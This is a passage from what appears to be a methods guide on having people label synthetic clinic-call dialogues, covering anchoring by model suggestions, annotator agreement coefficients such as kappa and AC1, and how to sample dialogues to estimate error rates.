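| Seconds per annotation | 54 | 66–79 |

GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns. Its score rose because the human labels had become more like GPT-4's. One theme, basing vaccination decisions on data, went from 4 excerpts to 19. The suggestions saved no time, although the aided workers had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. The aided workers reported more confidence in their work and did no worse on questions that tested basic understanding, so a developer would not have noticed the problem from either measure.

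Some of the change could be improvement, since a suggestion can remind people of a theme they overlooked. The experiment can't distinguish improvement from deference because it had no independent correct answer. The themes were also subjective, and the annotators were not experts. The effect may well be smaller for a question such as the patient's age, but suggestions could easily still sway how annotators judge omissions and vague answers.

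Checking procedures often ask annotators to confirm labels, which is easier than supplying them. In *ELTEX* (2025), a project on synthetic text about cyberattacks, annotators started from GPT-4o's scores and adjusted them, and GPT-4o was then over 95 percent accurate against the adjusted labels. In *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 20 people validated the labels on a tenth of the spoken-dialogue clips. The majority agreed with 97.9 percent of the labels for conversational actions, which is reassuring, but they too were confirming labels rather than supplying them.

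*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026), from the language-learning company Duolingo, avoids the problem by having annotators judge each sentence before anyone considers a model's answer. The team then uses disagreements with the model to decide which labels a senior expert should review.

### Reviews that edit and reviews that test

In 2023, Lu and colleagues made human review part of the writing process. In their system, DialGen, the model generated a stretch of an insurance call, and a reviewer who could see the scenario edited it or asked for a new version, for example one in which the caller corrected an earlier statement. The reviewer then marked the facts in the text, resolved any conflicts with earlier values, and asked for the next stretch. On average, a dialogue took eight stretches and nine full or partial regenerations, and reviewers deleted 20 percent of the generated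 turns.

Reviewers trained for an hour and received feedback on their first three to five dialogues. Each dialogue took 45 to 60 minutes and cost $14 to $19. The labels came from the finished text rather than from the scenario alone, which avoids many of the errors in labels that only record what a dialogue was meant to contain. However, the person who marked the facts had already read them in the scenario and helped to word them. Three of the workers later labelled 32 dialogues, and Lu and colleagues measured their agreement at an F1 of 78.5 percent. This figure reflects agreement among trained insiders, and outsiders might read the dialogues differently.

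Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) use different annotators to edit and to test the items in *GroupToM-Bench*, which measures how well models interpret groups whose members hide what they think. Experts write 240 scenarios, including each character's private intentions, and an answer key. Models then expand the scenarios into dialogues with an image of the scene. Annotators first check that the private intentions are coherent and the causes plausible, revise weak items, and discard those that need too many revisions. A second group, who took no part in constructing or reviewing the items, then answers the questions without the key.

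This second group scored between 88 and 92 percent at each of seven difficulty levels. Random guessing would score 6.7 percent on the multiple-choice levels, where a single wrong or missing option scores zero. Readers can therefore usually recover the hidden intentions from the finished material. The remaining errors could come from the readers or from the answer key, and the score doesn't distinguish between them. The equivalent for the clinic data is the first pass, which uses the blank form instead of questions.

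### Agreement with each other and with the label

After two annotators complete the first pass, the developer can separately calculate how often they agree with each other and how often they agree with the intended label.

Suppose 50 clinic calls have a penicillin allergy in the record, but in 30 of them neither the nurse nor the patient mentions allergies. Both annotators enter "not discussed" for those 30. They both enter "penicillin" for 19 of the others and disagree about the last, in which the patient mumbles the name of the drug. They agree on 49 of the 50 calls, or 98 percent, but their shared answer matches the intended label on only 19, or 38 percent. Most of the intended labels are wrong, so a developer who used them as an answer key would mistakenly dismiss two good annotators.

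If two annotators each match the intended label on 90 percent of the calls, both match it on at least 80 percent, so they must agree with each other on at least 80 percent.

Measuring agreement between annotators requires two people to label the same dialogue. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) had a model write text for a chosen class, then collected one human label for each of 1,638 examples. It correctly describes the result as agreement between people and the model's labels. But with only one human label per example, a mismatch could mean either a bad example or a careless annotator.

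In *MSI-Bench* (2026), people agreed with a model judge of spoken conversations on 82.6 percent of verdicts and with each other on 79.3 percent. But they had read the judge's written evidence before deciding, which may have biased their answers towards its verdicts.

### Claims, turns and whole dialogues

The unit of annotation should fit the type of error. Annotators should check for contradictions and unsupported statements claim by claim, because one turn can contain a correct age and a false allergy. To judge whether the nurse responded to what the patient had just said, they need to see that turn and the turns before it. Realism and repetition are easier to judge over a whole dialogue. An omission doesn't appear in any turn, so annotators have to go through the list of required facts and look for each one.

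Annotators may divide a turn into claims differently. Some count "I've had this cough for two days now" as one claim, and others count it as two. Using the record's fields as the list of required facts avoids this disagreement for those facts, and annotators then write down only the claims that the turn adds.

Yes/no questions are usually better than rating scales for judging errors. An average faithfulness of 4.2 out of 5 could mean that a few calls were badly wrong or that many were slightly off. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compared scales and side-by-side choices with yes/no labels for specific behaviours in each turn, such as contradicting the other speaker. It concluded that the behaviour labels were better suited to measuring separate aspects of a chatbot's quality. Google Research also splits complex questions about health answers into smaller yes/no questions.

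Each type of error needs its own question. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) found that annotators tended to put a harmful conversation in one category even when several applied, for example under financial harm but not under non-violent crime. If annotators labeled the clinic calls from a single list of error types, they might mark the invented fever but not the dangerous advice in the same turn.

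*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) combines these ideas in a study of dialogue summaries. For every error type, annotators answer yes or no, give a reason and mark the sentence. The omission rate depends heavily on what counts as an omission. In this study, 29.7 percent of summaries skipped a whole turn, while 73.4 percent left out at least some detail. In a clinic call, the scenario lists the facts that must appear, which removes most of this ambiguity.

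### Guidelines, a pilot and planted errors

Written guidelines need an example of each possible answer and rules for awkward cases, such as "nearly sixty" for an age. Gao and colleagues found many such cases only while annotating and added rules as they went, including one for how to treat "I was vegetarian 10 years ago" as evidence about the speaker's diet.

A pilot round exposes gaps in the guidelines with little effort. The two annotators in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) labelled 300 conversations by whether the user's task had been completed, and agreed on 62 percent (kappa 0.25). Most disagreements involved chats with no task, such as a user who only said "Hi", and one sentence in the guidelines on how to label such chats could have settled them.

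The pilot should include plenty of faulty calls, because annotators who agree on sound calls may still disagree on faulty ones. In *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (2026), agreement among human raters was above 87 percent for coherent replies but between 3 and 33 percent for incoherent ones.

A pilot can also reveal faults in the generator. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) had three people judge whether synthetic dialogues were plausible in a pilot batch and a pre-release batch, and refined its generation rules between the two. Unanimous agreement rose from 81 to 89 percent.

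Planted errors test whether annotators are still paying attention. For example, the developer changes "two days" to "two weeks" in the patient's line of an error-free clinic call and mixes the call in with the others. The annotator should mark a contradiction in the second pass. *Play Favorites* (2025) planted items that deserved low ratings, removed annotators who repeatedly missed them, and had others redo their work. Finch and colleagues tested annotators beforehand with three handmade conversations, showing them the correct labels and explanations after each one. Only those who made few enough mistakes on the third could continue.

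Obvious planted errors identify annotators who aren't reading, but are a poor test of whether annotators can spot subtle errors. It is more useful to mix in a few errors that take the task's skills to notice, such as a patient's husband appearing after she has said she lives alone. The planted calls must stay out of the training data and the reported error rate.

### Who judges, and who settles disputes

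Careful crowdworkers can complete most of the clinic form without medical training, but a nurse, doctor or pharmacist needs to judge the nurse's advice. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from scientific question answering. A model described how a microphone array was tested, and its developer noted that the answer lacked detail. A scientist who knew the project saw that the answer also had the tests in the wrong order.

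Experts benefit from a checklist too. The study's list of 20 error patterns seemed to help ten other scientists notice subtle hallucinations and citation errors they had missed. Experts told only to "check the medicine" may overlook similar errors.

Annotators should finish their labels independently before anyone discusses them. An adjudicator, often a more experienced third person, then reads both answers and the reasons for them. For disputes from the first pass, the adjudicator should not see the intended label either, because it would anchor their decision too. The developer should also keep the original answers, because agreement after discussion does not measure independent agreement.

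Adjudicators need a rule for cases that stay unclear. Gao and colleagues keep the original annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it. For training data, dropping the dialogue may be safer.

If adjudicators review only disputed labels, they won't catch errors that the person and the model both made. In the deception study, a person and a model disagreed on 846 of 12,960 trials. A second person labelled those 846 and agreed with the first on 611, but no second person labelled the other 12,114. *SynthAVE* (2026) similarly sent disputed labels for product data to experts and kept the undisputed synthetic labels. An adjudicator should also read some of the cases on which everyone agreed.

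### The rubric applied to one call

Suppose a patient opens a clinic call with "I've had this cough for two days, and I can't take penicillin." The nurse asks for their age, and the patient replies, "Fifty-eight. I was up all night with a fever, too." The nurse says amoxicillin would be safe and promises to ask the doctor for some. The scenario lists no fever and forbids new symptoms.

| Pass | Question | Unit | Answer for this call |
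|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What belongs in each field of the form? | Field | 58; cough and fever; two days; penicillin |
| 1 | Do any statements contradict an earlier turn? | Claim | No |
| 1, clinician | Is any medical statement false or dangerous? | Claim | Yes, the advice on amoxicillin |
| 1 | Could this be a real call? | Dialogue | Yes, though a little abrupt |
| 2 | Does any statement contradict the scenario? | Claim | No |
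| 2 | Is any statement unsupported? | Claim | Yes, the fever |
| 2 | Is any required fact missing? | Field | No |
| 2 | Does the dialogue break a constraint? | Constraint | Yes, the patient mentions the allergy before the nurse asks |

The completed form differs from the intended one only in the symptom field. The developer could correct that label by adding the fever and then use the call to train a form-filling model, if the order in which facts emerge doesn't matter. To train an assistant that speaks as the nurse, the developer would first have to rewrite the line about amoxicillin.

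## Measuring agreement between annotators beyond chance

Suppose two annotators independently label the same 200 clinic calls as "faithful" or "hallucinated", where "hallucinated" means that the call contains at least one hallucination. Their labels combine as follows:

| | B: faithful | B: hallucinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: faithful | 180 | 8 | 188 |
| A: hallucinated | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 188 | 12 | 200 |

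The two annotators give the same label to 184 of the 200 calls, so raw agreement is 0.92. They would reach 1.00 if they both labeled every call faithful without reading it. Of the 20 calls that at least one annotator flagged, both flagged only 4.

Chance-corrected coefficients compare raw agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Most have the form

(Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

where Aₒ is raw agreement and Aₑ is expected agreement. The result is 1 if the annotators always agree and 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected. Expected agreement is not something anyone can observe. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that it follows from a model of how people would have labelled the items without the agreement of interest. Different coefficients use different models, which is why they can disagree so badly about one table.

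### Four models of chance

Cohen's kappa assumes that each annotator keeps their own rate of flagging but spreads the flags over the calls at random. If A flags a share p₁ of the calls and B flags a share p₂, the probability that both flag a given call is p₁p₂, and the probability that neither does is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Expected agreement is the sum:

Aₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Each annotator flagged 12 of 200 calls, or 6 percent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.0036 + 0.8836 = 0.8872. Observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or 0.29.

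Scott's pi assumes that both annotators flag at one shared rate p, the average of their two rates:

Aₑ = p² + (1 − p)²

In this table both annotators flag calls at the same rate, so pi is also 0.29. Kappa and pi differ when one annotator flags more than the other. If A alone had flagged all 16 disputed calls, A would have flagged 20 calls and B only 4. Raw agreement and pi would stay the same, but kappa would rise to 0.31, which is odd for a measure of agreement because the annotators would now disagree about how common hallucinations are.

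Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) only rescales raw agreement. It fixes expected agreement at 0.5, as if both annotators tossed a coin, so raw agreement of 0.92 becomes (0.92 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.84.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa and pi. The model behind it is that annotators guess on some items and judge the rest properly, and that only guesses produce chance agreement. A guess between two labels matches the other annotator's label half the time. Nobody can see how often annotators guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the labels split, as 4p(1 − p). This is 1 when half the labels are "hallucinated" and 0 when every label is the same. Multiplying the two gives

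Aₑ = ½ × 4p(1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

For the 200 calls, expected agreement is 0.1128 and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or 0.91. With more than two categories, expected agreement is the sum of pₖ(1 − pₖ) over the categories, divided by the number of categories minus one. Zec and colleagues (2017) note in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* that expected agreement can never exceed 0.5.

With two categories, AC1's expected agreement is one minus that of Scott's pi. Here, the values are 0.1128 for AC1 and 0.8872 for pi. AC1 therefore subtracts the rate at which two annotators labelling at random under pi's chance model would disagree.

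Agreement on the hallucinated class, which needs no model of chance, is the share of "hallucinated" labels that the other annotator matched. The two annotators gave 24 such labels, 8 of them on the 4 calls that both flagged, so this agreement is 8/24, or 0.33.

| Measure | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | How often the two labels match |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | How far matches exceed those of random flags at the same rates |
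| AC1 | 0.91 | How far matches exceed those that Gwet's model puts down to guessing |
| PABAK | 0.84 | How far matches exceed those of two coin tosses |
| Agreement on "hallucinated" | 0.33 | How often a second annotator confirms a flag |
| Agreement on "faithful" | 0.96 | How often a second annotator confirms an all-clear |

The 0.33 matters most to a developer who wants to remove faulty calls, because it means that two out of three flags depend on which annotator read the call.

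### High agreement and a kappa of zero

Suppose instead that the two annotators had both said "faithful" 92 times, both said "hallucinated" 92 times, and disagreed on the same 16 calls. Raw agreement would still be 0.92, but kappa would be 0.84 instead of 0.29. Only the prevalence of the hallucinated label has changed. Feinstein and Cicchetti described this prevalence paradox in *High Agreement but Low Kappa* (1990). When nearly all items fall in one category, expected agreement is so high that even high raw agreement barely exceeds it.

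*BANTMEDQA* (Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case. It is a set of medical questions that people in Bangladesh posted online, with answers written by doctors. Two other doctors from the same pool of ten rated each of 2,000 answers as acceptable or not. Both accepted 1,804 answers, both rejected 4, and they disagreed on 192, with 96 each way. Raw agreement was 0.904, AC1 was 0.894 and PABAK was 0.808, but kappa was −0.011.

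Kappa is more informative here than Ahmed and colleagues allow. They call it "uninformative" under such skew, though they are right not to claim high chance-corrected agreement. Each doctor rejected 5 percent of the 2,000 answers. If they had picked these at random, both would have rejected about 5 of the same answers, and they rejected 4. When one doctor rejected an answer, the other was no more likely than usual to reject it. The 95 percent confidence interval for kappa runs from −0.050 to 0.029, so this result is unlikely to be due to a small sample.

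The result matters because the project then discarded every answer with at least one rejection. That rule is strict, but the agreement figures don't show that the 196 discarded answers were worse than the ones it kept. They may have been, since one doctor could have rightly rejected an answer for leaving out a warning, and another doctor could have rightly rejected a different answer for a wrong dose. A third doctor could settle the question by rereading the discarded answers alongside some of the accepted ones.

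### Whether AC1 repairs kappa

The case for AC1 begins with a defect of kappa. Menzner and Leidner give formulas for annotators who see the correct label but get 10 percent of labels wrong, and for annotators who ignore the item and assign labels at random, at the true rate. The table applies these formulas at prevalences of 50, 20 and 3 percent. Menzner and Leidner simulated the first two, and the third is closer to what a developer might face in a well-filtered dataset.

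| Annotators | Prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time | 50% | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 20% | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Wrong 10% of the time | 3% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Guessing at the true rate | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guessing at the true rate | 20% | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Guessing at the true rate | 3% | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

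The annotators in the first three rows are equally good, but their kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.17 as hallucinations become rarer. A developer comparing kappa across two datasets could easily conclude that one team was careless when its data just contained fewer hallucinations.

Several researchers have therefore recommended AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which Gwet co-authored, recommends it based on diagnoses of personality disorder from interviews with 67 patients. Menzner and Leidner also cite simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao (2022), in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

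Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that AC1 is a different measure from kappa rather than a corrected version of it. At a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 rises as prevalence moves away from 50 percent, while kappa falls. When the two annotators' labels are unrelated, kappa is 0 but AC1 can be positive or negative. At 3 percent prevalence (the bottom row of the table), annotators who never read the dialogues score 0.94 on AC1, while those who read them and are right nine times out of ten score 0.77.

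The same thing happens in the 200 clinic calls. Two annotators who each flagged 6 percent of calls at random would get an AC1 of about 0.87, not far below the actual 0.91. Menzner and Leidner recommend calculating the lowest value a coefficient could take, given how often the annotators used each label. If A and B had each flagged 12 calls with none in common, AC1 would still have been 0.86, while kappa would have been −0.06.

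A defender of AC1 could reply that trained annotators do not flag calls at random, so a coefficient need not be 0 for people who do. Under Gwet's model, if annotators choose "faithful" nearly every time, this implies that they guessed on few items. That is sometimes reasonable, but an annotator who has stopped paying attention also chooses "faithful" nearly every time, and we cannot tell the two cases apart from the labels alone.

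For hallucination data, Vach and Gerke's argument is the stronger one. AC1 is steadier than kappa when labels are skewed largely because it then makes so small a correction for chance. It is within about 0.01 of raw agreement for both the clinic calls and the Bangladeshi doctors, so it adds almost nothing once raw agreement has been reported. Kappa is poor for comparing datasets with different prevalences, but it does show whether the annotators' flags coincide more often than random flags would.

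### More annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Cohen's kappa suits two fixed annotators who both label everything. Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to three or more labels per item. It averages the share of annotator pairs that agree on each dialogue, and calculates expected agreement from the pooled labels. Annotators can change between dialogues, provided each dialogue gets the same number of labels. Fleiss' kappa therefore fits the Bangladeshi doctors' rotating pairs better than Cohen's kappa, although both give the same figure there because the rejection rates were equal.

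The same project used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement among three language models that sorted the questions into 15 medical categories. All three agreed on 83.4 percent of questions, and kappa was 0.86. The doctors agreed with each other more often, but their kappa was about zero. The models regularly used many categories, so they would rarely have agreed by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha is the one to use when some labels are missing, for example because an annotator skipped calls or joined late. It compares disagreements instead of agreements:

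α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is observed disagreement and Dₑ is expected disagreement. With complete yes/no labels, alpha differs from pi only by a small correction for sample size, and both round to 0.29 for the 200 calls. Menzner and Leidner warn against recording a missing label as "no", since an annotator who never saw a call has not judged it faithful.

Alpha also works with any definition of distance between two labels, which matters for ratings on a scale. Two annotators who rate a call's realism at 4 and 5 nearly agree, but ordinary kappa treats their ratings as no closer than 1 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger gaps more heavily. With the common quadratic weights, a one-step gap on a five-point scale counts 1/16 as much as a four-step gap. Cicchetti and Fleiss, in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*, found weighted kappa the appropriate statistic for ordered scales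 and put the minimum number of cases between 20 and 100, depending on how many points the scale has. AC1 also has a weighted version, called AC2.

Ahmed and colleagues had two doctors score 600 model answers on a five-point scale. The scores matched exactly for 62.5 percent of the answers and were within one point for 93.8 percent, and weighted kappa was 0.76. This agreement is adequate for comparing average scores between models. It would be less adequate for selecting only answers rated 4 or higher, since a one-point disagreement could then decide whether an answer was kept.

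### Several kinds of error in one dialogue

Menzner and Leidner combine annotators' answers to separate yes/no questions about each type of error into one agreement score. They calculate the share of questions on which a pair of annotators agree, including questions that both answer "no", and then apply one of the chance corrections.

In Menzner and Leidner's worked example, three annotators looked for 31 types of bias in four sentences from news articles. Twenty of the types never came up, and they calculated agreement both with and without those types.

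| Types included | Raw agreement | Pi-style coefficient | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| The 11 that occurred | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

Four sentences are far too few to draw conclusions about these annotators, but the same arithmetic applies to samples of any size. The overall coefficient is a weighted average of the coefficients for each error type. The pi-style version weights each type by 2p(1 − p), so a type that nobody ever selects has no effect. AC1 gives the most weight to the types with the most lopsided labels, so a developer could raise it by adding to the list error types that never occur.

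Joint "no" answers can be meaningful agreement. Menzner and Leidner give the example of aircraft engineers with a checklist of defects, where an unticked box is a finding. The same goes for a nurse who checks every call for dangerous advice and finds none. They suggest settling the list before annotation starts and keeping it unchanged, provided the annotators really consider every entry. For training data, the agreement figure for each question matters more than the total, which can hide a question on which the annotators hardly agree.

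### What 91 percent unanimity can mean

*SaFeR-Steer*, which refined its generation rules between two test batches, also had three annotators judge whether 500 of its final training dialogues were plausible, and reports 91 percent agreement. A dialogue counts as agreed if all three judged it plausible or all three judged it not plausible.

Three annotators who ignored the dialogues and said "plausible" at random 97 percent of the time would also be unanimous on 91 percent:

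0.97³ + 0.03³ = 0.913

If the annotators had chosen labels at random, saying "plausible" half the time, they would have been unanimous on only 25 percent of the items. Whether 91 percent is impressive therefore depends on how many of the labels were "plausible", which the paper does not report.

The range of possible values for Fleiss' kappa shows how much information is missing. All three annotators agree on 91% of items and split two to one on the other 9%. In a two-to-one split, one of the three pairs still agrees, so the average pairwise agreement is 0.91 + 0.09/3 = 0.94.

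| Share of labels that are "plausible" | Expected agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.91 | 0.37 |
| 97% | 0.94 | −0.03 |

The last row is the highest share possible with 91 percent unanimity. It would require all the unanimous votes to be for "plausible" and every split to be two to one in favour.

In the pilot batch, all three annotators had agreed on 81 percent of the dialogues. Annotators answering at random would also reach this figure if each said "plausible" about 93 percent of the time. The later rise to 91 percent may therefore reflect more believable dialogues rather than better agreement. Nor does the figure establish that the dialogues were plausible, because it includes unanimous rejections. The share of dialogues that all three annotators accepted would have measured plausibility more directly,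 which is presumably what the project cared about.

### Confidence intervals

All these figures come from samples, and those for rare labels can be very imprecise. The standard large-sample formulas give the following 95 percent intervals for the 200 clinic calls:

| Measure | Value | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.96 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| AC1 | 0.91 | 0.86 to 0.96 |
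| Agreement on "hallucinated" | 0.33 | 0.09 to 0.58 |

The data are compatible with agreement barely above chance and with moderate agreement. Kappa depends heavily on the 4 calls that both annotators flagged, so the estimate is imprecise no matter how many other calls the table contains. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many calls. Adding known faulty calls requires less annotation, but kappa then describes agreement on the enriched mixture, not on the dataset.

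The formulas for kappa's confidence interval can give a misleadingly narrow result when a cell of the agreement table is empty. Ahmed and colleagues had two annotators check whether 500 automatically rewritten questions kept their meaning. Both approved 490, and each rejected 5 that the other approved, so the cell for questions rejected by both was empty. Kappa was −0.010, with an interval from −0.016 to −0.004. If both had rejected just one of the disputed questions, kappa would have been 0.17, far outside the interval. The interval is therefore not firm evidence that the annotators agreed less than expected by chance.

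For three or more annotators, Gwet argues in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* that the variance formula in widely used software, including SPSS, is invalid for confidence intervals, and proposes a replacement. Another option is a bootstrap, which draws whole dialogues at random with replacement to keep each dialogue's labels together, recalculates the coefficient, and repeats this a few thousand times. The bootstrap, too, can mislead when a cell is empty.

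### Why fixed thresholds fail

Many papers describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Values of zero or below are "poor", those above zero and up to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline.

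On this scale, agreement on the 200 calls is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The interval for kappa alone runs from "slight" to "moderate". Vach and Gerke say the bands should not be applied to AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same advice. Even for kappa, the bands do not account for prevalence. The annotators who were wrong 10 percent of the time would move from "substantial" to "slight" as hallucinations became rarer, even though their error rate stayed the same.

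The level of agreement needed also depends on the stakes. *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition*, a study of growth marks in milk teeth, notes that reliability good enough for psychology might be unacceptable in medicine or forensics. For the clinic data, a developer could tolerate a fair amount of disagreement about whether a call sounds abrupt. But if two clinicians disagreed about a third of the calls that either of them had flagged for dangerous advice, the labels would not be safe to use without adjudication, however their agreement was described.

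### Agreement on the wrong answer

Suppose neither annotator knows that amoxicillin is a penicillin. They read 200 calls, some of which contain the dangerous advice, and approve the medicine in all of them. Raw agreement and AC1 are both 1. Kappa is undefined because expected agreement is also 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. None of these results reveals the error. Annotators who share a gap in knowledge, a badly worded guideline or a model's suggested label tend to make the same mistakes, and every coefficient counts a shared mistake as agreement.

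Annotators can also label data correctly and have later users misread what the labels mean. BigCloneBench is a collection of more than eight million pairs of Java methods (small units of program code). Its human judges decided whether a single method performed a given task, such as copying a file, even if that task was a minor part of the method. A program then paired methods that shared a task. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, 2025) checked 406 pairs from a subset that researchers had treated as examples of code that does the same job overall. It estimates that 93.9 percent of the pairs in that subset do different jobs overall. Of the 179 papers it reviewed, 128 may have results affected by this. Perfect agreement among the original judges would not have prevented the problem, because nobody had asked them whether two methods did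 the same job.

A clinic developer could make the same mistake by asking whether a call mentions penicillin and then using the answers to label whether the patient is allergic to it.

Low agreement doesn't prove that the labels are bad. Two careful annotators can reasonably differ on whether a call sounds real, and forcing them to agree would discard information about how people hear it. But they should be able to quickly resolve a disagreement about a fact, such as whether the patient gave an age of 58.

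### What to report together

The table of counts is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any two-annotator coefficient from it. With more than two annotators, the equivalent is the number of dialogues with each combination of votes. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting at least one alternative next to it. Otherwise, a project with skewed labels can compute every coefficient and publish only the AC1. They also recommend reporting the number of items and annotators, raw agreement, the prevalence of each label and confidence intervals.

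A short report on the clinic calls could read: "Two annotators independently labelled 200 calls. Each flagged 12 as hallucinated, including 4 that both flagged. Raw agreement was 0.92, Cohen's kappa was 0.29 (95 percent interval 0.04 to 0.54), and agreement on the hallucinated class was 0.33. AC1 was 0.91."

A developer with these results should not yet rely on one annotator's flags to clean the data or count its errors. A good first step is to have an adjudicator review the 16 disputed calls. If most contain real hallucinations, the annotators are missing errors and need a checklist or more time per call. If most are false alarms, the guidelines are probably unclear about what the model was allowed to invent.

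## Choosing which dialogues people label and estimating the error rate

Suppose an adjudicator has settled the disputes over the 200 clinic calls, so each call has one final label. The developer plans to train on 10,000 calls. Whether the error rate among the 200 is a fair estimate for the 10,000 depends on how the developer picked the 200.

### Which dialogues the rate describes

An error rate describes a population, the full set of dialogues it is meant to cover. For synthetic data, the population could be everything the model generated or only the dialogues that passed the checkers, and the two can have very different rates. In the earlier example of 1,000 clinic calls, 10 percent were faulty before filtering and 5.4 percent afterwards. The rate before filtering is useful for choosing a generating model or prompt, but the rate afterwards matters more for training because the trained model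 never sees the discarded calls.

The error rate also applies to only one release of the data. A new prompt, model or filter can change it, so the developer has to sample each release again. If the training run repeats some calls, the developer has to count them as many times as they are used. For example, if every call involving an allergy is used three times, each one counts three times in the error rate.

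Once the release is final, the developer can number its dialogues and have a program draw the sample at random. Annotators then need to label every dialogue in the sample. If they can skip long or confusing calls, or the developer swaps a garbled call for a tidier one, the sample will contain too many calls that are easy to label, which probably have fewer errors.

### Random, stratified and convenience samples

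In a simple random sample, every possible set of 200 calls is equally likely to be chosen. The share of faulty calls in the sample is then an unbiased estimate, meaning its average over all possible samples equals the true share, though any one sample can differ from the true share by chance.

A stratified sample divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. This guarantees enough calls of a rare kind. Suppose that in 500 of the 10,000 calls, the patient has to withhold an allergy until asked. A simple random sample of 200 would include about 10 of these, too few to judge them separately. The developer could instead draw 100 of them and 100 ordinary calls. To get the overall rate, each stratum's rate counts in proportion to the stratum's share of the population:

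p = Σ Wₕpₕ

Here Wₕ is the share of the population in stratum *h*, and pₕ is the error rate that annotators found there. If 30 of the 100 harder calls and 5 of the 100 ordinary ones are faulty, the overall rate is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 5, or 6.25 percent. The equal split makes this estimate less precise than one from a simple random sample of 200, because only 100 labels cover the ordinary calls that make up most of the data. The margin of error is about 4.1 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the simple random sample.

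A convenience sample consists of whatever was easiest to get, such as the first 200 calls in the file. If the generator worked through its scenarios in order, those calls may all be about coughs. Calls that the developer picked by hand may not represent the whole file either. Weighting can't correct a hand-picked sample because it requires knowing each call's chance of selection. A labelled call with a 1 in 50 chance counts as 50 calls, but nobody knows the chance that a developer browsing the file would pick a particular call.

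Some researchers group similar dialogues into clusters and label those nearest each cluster's centre, as Ren and colleagues did in their study of real chats. This gives a varied sample, but the error rate estimated from it can be far off. Suppose the 10,000 clinic calls form one cluster of 5,500 routine calls, 2 percent of them faulty, and nine clusters of 500 unusual calls each, 20 percent of them faulty. The true error rate is 10.1 percent. If the developer labels the same number of calls from every cluster and takes a plain average, the expected estimate is 18.2 percent, because unusual calls make up 90 percent of the sample but only 45 percent of the data.

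Weighting each cluster by its size would correct this if the developer had drawn calls at random within each cluster. Weighting does not fully correct a sample of calls near the centres, because calls at the edges could not be selected. Those calls may well contain more errors, since a detail that doesn't belong, such as a husband or a fever, makes a call less like its neighbours.

### How far a random sample can be off

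Khandelwal and colleagues found hallucinations in 40 of 200 randomly chosen *ToolWeave* dialogues, or 20 percent. Researchers usually express the uncertainty in such an estimate with a 95 percent confidence interval. If they repeatedly drew samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook formula for a rate *p* from *n* dialogues is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when errors are rare. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson interval instead:

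[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.96. The table compares the two formulas.

| Faulty dialogues | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 14.5% to 25.5% | 15.0% to 26.1% |
| 4 of 200 | 0.1% to 3.9% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 1 of 43 | −2.2% to 6.8% | 0.4% to 12.1% |
| 0 of 43 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.2% |

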